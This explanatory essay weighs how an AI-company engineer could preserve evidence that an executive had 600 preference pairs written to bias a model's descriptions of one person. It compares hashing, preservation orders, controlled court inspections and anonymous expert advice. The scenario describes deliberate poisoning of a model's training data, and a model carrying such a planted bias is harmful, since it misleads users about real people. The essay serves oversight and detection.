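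Judges can take months to order a company to keep its data. The newspapers raised OpenAI's deletion of output logs in January 2025. In *Order*, Wang (2025) recalls that she first refused to make the company keep everything, after OpenAI cited users' wishes and privacy laws. On 13 May, almost four months after the newspapers raised the issue, she ordered it to preserve the logs. The order applied only "on a going forward basis", so it did not cover logs OpenAI had already deleted. That October, the court largely ended the obligation in its *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025).

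Destroying files can also be a crime. Under FindLaw's text of *18 U.S.C. § 1519*, a person who knowingly alters, destroys or conceals a record to obstruct a federal investigation faces up to 20 years in prison. The section also covers acts "in relation to or contemplation of" an investigation, so it can apply before one begins. According to the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Obstruction of Justice*, obstruction need not be the defendant's main intention, but it must be a substantial one. Someone who tries to delete emails but fails has not broken this section. The section applies to whistleblowers too, so the engineer should not delete her own messages that make her look bad.

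Retraining is harder to classify than deletion. If the company trains the bias out of its model and keeps the old checkpoint, it has destroyed nothing and may have just fixed a fault. If it overwrites the old checkpoint after hearing of a complaint, it may have destroyed the only copy of the model that customers used. A checkpoint is plausibly a "record" under § 1519, but a prosecutor would have to prove that the executive meant to obstruct an investigation, not just to repair the model or save storage. In a civil case, the company might argue that it can replace the checkpoint by repeating the training. That would be expensive, and the new model might not behave exactly like the old one.

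### A fingerprint instead of a file

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file's contents. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The same file always gives the same fingerprint. For a file containing only the word "hello", it begins 2cf24dba, and capitalizing the "h" changes that to 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files that share a fingerprint, or to reconstruct a long file from its fingerprint.

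Suppose the engineer hashes the file that holds the 600 pairs, and her lawyer records the hash in a dated letter. Eight months later, the company gives an agency a file with the same name, and the agency runs the same program on it. If the 64 characters match, the file is identical to the one she hashed. They won't match if someone has softened even one answer. The method also works for the two-terabyte checkpoint. At half a gigabyte per second, the program takes about 67 minutes to read it, and she still leaves with only 64 characters. An auditor could then check that the company is presenting that checkpoint and not a cleaned-up one.

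A mismatch proves less than a match because it may have an innocent explanation. The hash also changes if the company saves the same pairs in another format. A hash can also give away content that is easy to guess, though nobody could guess 600 long pairs. If a text file says only "Approved", anyone who has its hash can hash a list of likely replies and compare the results.

A hash doesn't show what a file means, who wrote it, or whether the company trained a model on it or still has it. If the company deletes the pairs, the engineer has her testimony and 64 characters that she can't match to anything. The company might object that she had no permission to hash the file for this purpose, though it would struggle to call the hash a trade secret, because a rival could do nothing with it.

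### Inspection on the company's terms or a court's

Lawyers in copyright cases have worked out how to examine training data without taking it away. In March 2025 the newspapers and Microsoft, which they are also suing, agreed on a procedure for inspecting data used to post-train OpenAI's models. The *Stipulation and Order re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) requires reviewers to work on a laptop in a secure room and bans them from bringing in phones, cameras or drives. They can search the data and ask Microsoft to install software they need. They may write down file names and statistics, such as the number of search hits, but may not copy the data into their notes. They can request limited extracts for court papers, and Microsoft has seven business days to produce them or object.

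A similar procedure would suit the engineer's dataset. A reviewer could check whether other pairs offset the 600 and request the 600 as an extract, while the rest stayed in the room. Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) reports that OpenAI accepted comparable conditions in California, where reviewers examine its training data on a computer with no network access. Courts can also protect descriptions of the data. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) reports that a judge let OpenAI seal the size and technical specifications of one dataset.

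These procedures cover data, not experiments on a model. But the federal rules also let a party test or sample an opponent's electronic information, and they let a judge appoint a neutral expert. The expert could run the current model and the old checkpoint on the company's own machines, ask both about several chief executives, and file the results under seal. A government institute could run the same test, but if it needed the company's consent, it may face restrictions like those on the researchers at OpenAI, who could not query the main model they were investigating. In the EU, Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose models in some circumstances and request access to them.

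Companies also dispute who may see their confidential documents. OpenAI tried to keep the newspapers' expert, the computer scientist Ricardo Baeza-Yates, from seeing its documents because he worked for another AI company. Wang let him see them because OpenAI had not shown that his employer was a "meaningful competitor", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails to Block AI Researcher From Seeing Files in NYT Row* (2025).

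An inspector sees only what the company puts on the machine. A dishonest company could remove the 600 pairs before loading the dataset, and the inspector might not notice without a hash or an employee's testimony.

### Limited disclosure and anonymous advice

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which designs checks for treaties between states, proposes that the parties agree in advance on what staff may reveal. Employees could describe a violation in general terms and tell inspectors what to investigate, but could send them models, data or code only through a system that keeps the material confidential. In one version, the developer loads claims about its work onto a supervised computer. An employee reads the claims related to her job while a representative of each side watches her without being able to see the screen. The inspectors take away a hash of the claims to check that the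 developer has made the same claims elsewhere.

A national law could set the same limit. The engineer could then describe the executive's order and name the files, but could not send the 600 pairs herself. The proposal's weakness is that a developer might confine a violation to a few loyal people. A large project has many potential witnesses, since the paper counts 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, but three people could write 600 preference pairs. If all three are loyal to the executive, the inspectors may find nobody who will talk.

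An employee who isn't sure whether anything is wrong can ask an expert without revealing a secret. AIWI, an organisation that supports people at leading AI companies who want to raise concerns, runs a service for this, Third Opinion. The employee submits a question anonymously and leaves out confidential information. AIWI finds independent experts, sends them the question and returns their answers through an encrypted tool. If she is still worried, AIWI helps her find a lawyer and, where the law permits, introduces the experts to the lawyer.

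An expert could tell the engineer from published research whether a few hundred preference pairs can change how a model describes one person. She could not safely ask whether these 600 pairs did so, because the expert would have to see them, and the DTSA immunity does not cover showing them to AIWI or its experts. The service can help her decide whether to see a lawyer, but an expert's general answer is not evidence against her company.

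### How the options compare

The speeds in the table are rough estimates.

| Option | Secrecy | Speed | Strength of proof | Does it need an authority? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sworn statement | High, if it leaves out techniques | Days | Moderate, because it is one person's word | Yes, to obtain the files |
| Subpoena | Investigators see the files | Months or years | Strong, if the files survive | Yes |
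| Preservation demand | Files stay put, but the company learns of the dispute | Days for a letter, months for a court order | None by itself | Only to enforce it |
| Hash | High, unless the content is easy to guess | Minutes or hours | Strong proof that a file is unchanged, none of what it means | Yes, to obtain the file |
| Controlled inspection | High, since only notes and extracts leave | Months | Strong, if the company presents the real data and model | Yes, unless the company consents |
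| Anonymous expert advice | High, if the question is general | Days or weeks | None | No |

The engineer's best plan for the dataset and the checkpoint is probably to write a declaration that includes their hashes and have her lawyer give it to an agency that will quickly tell the company to preserve the files. She would avoid most of the legal risk of copying them, and a controlled inspection would produce better evidence than her lawyer could get from two terabytes of weights on a drive.

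The executive's messages are different because they are small, easy to delete and fairly safe to copy for a lawyer. If the first agency ignores her and the company then deletes the messages, she can't recover them from her declaration and hashes, but a lawyer who has a copy could still give it to another agency.
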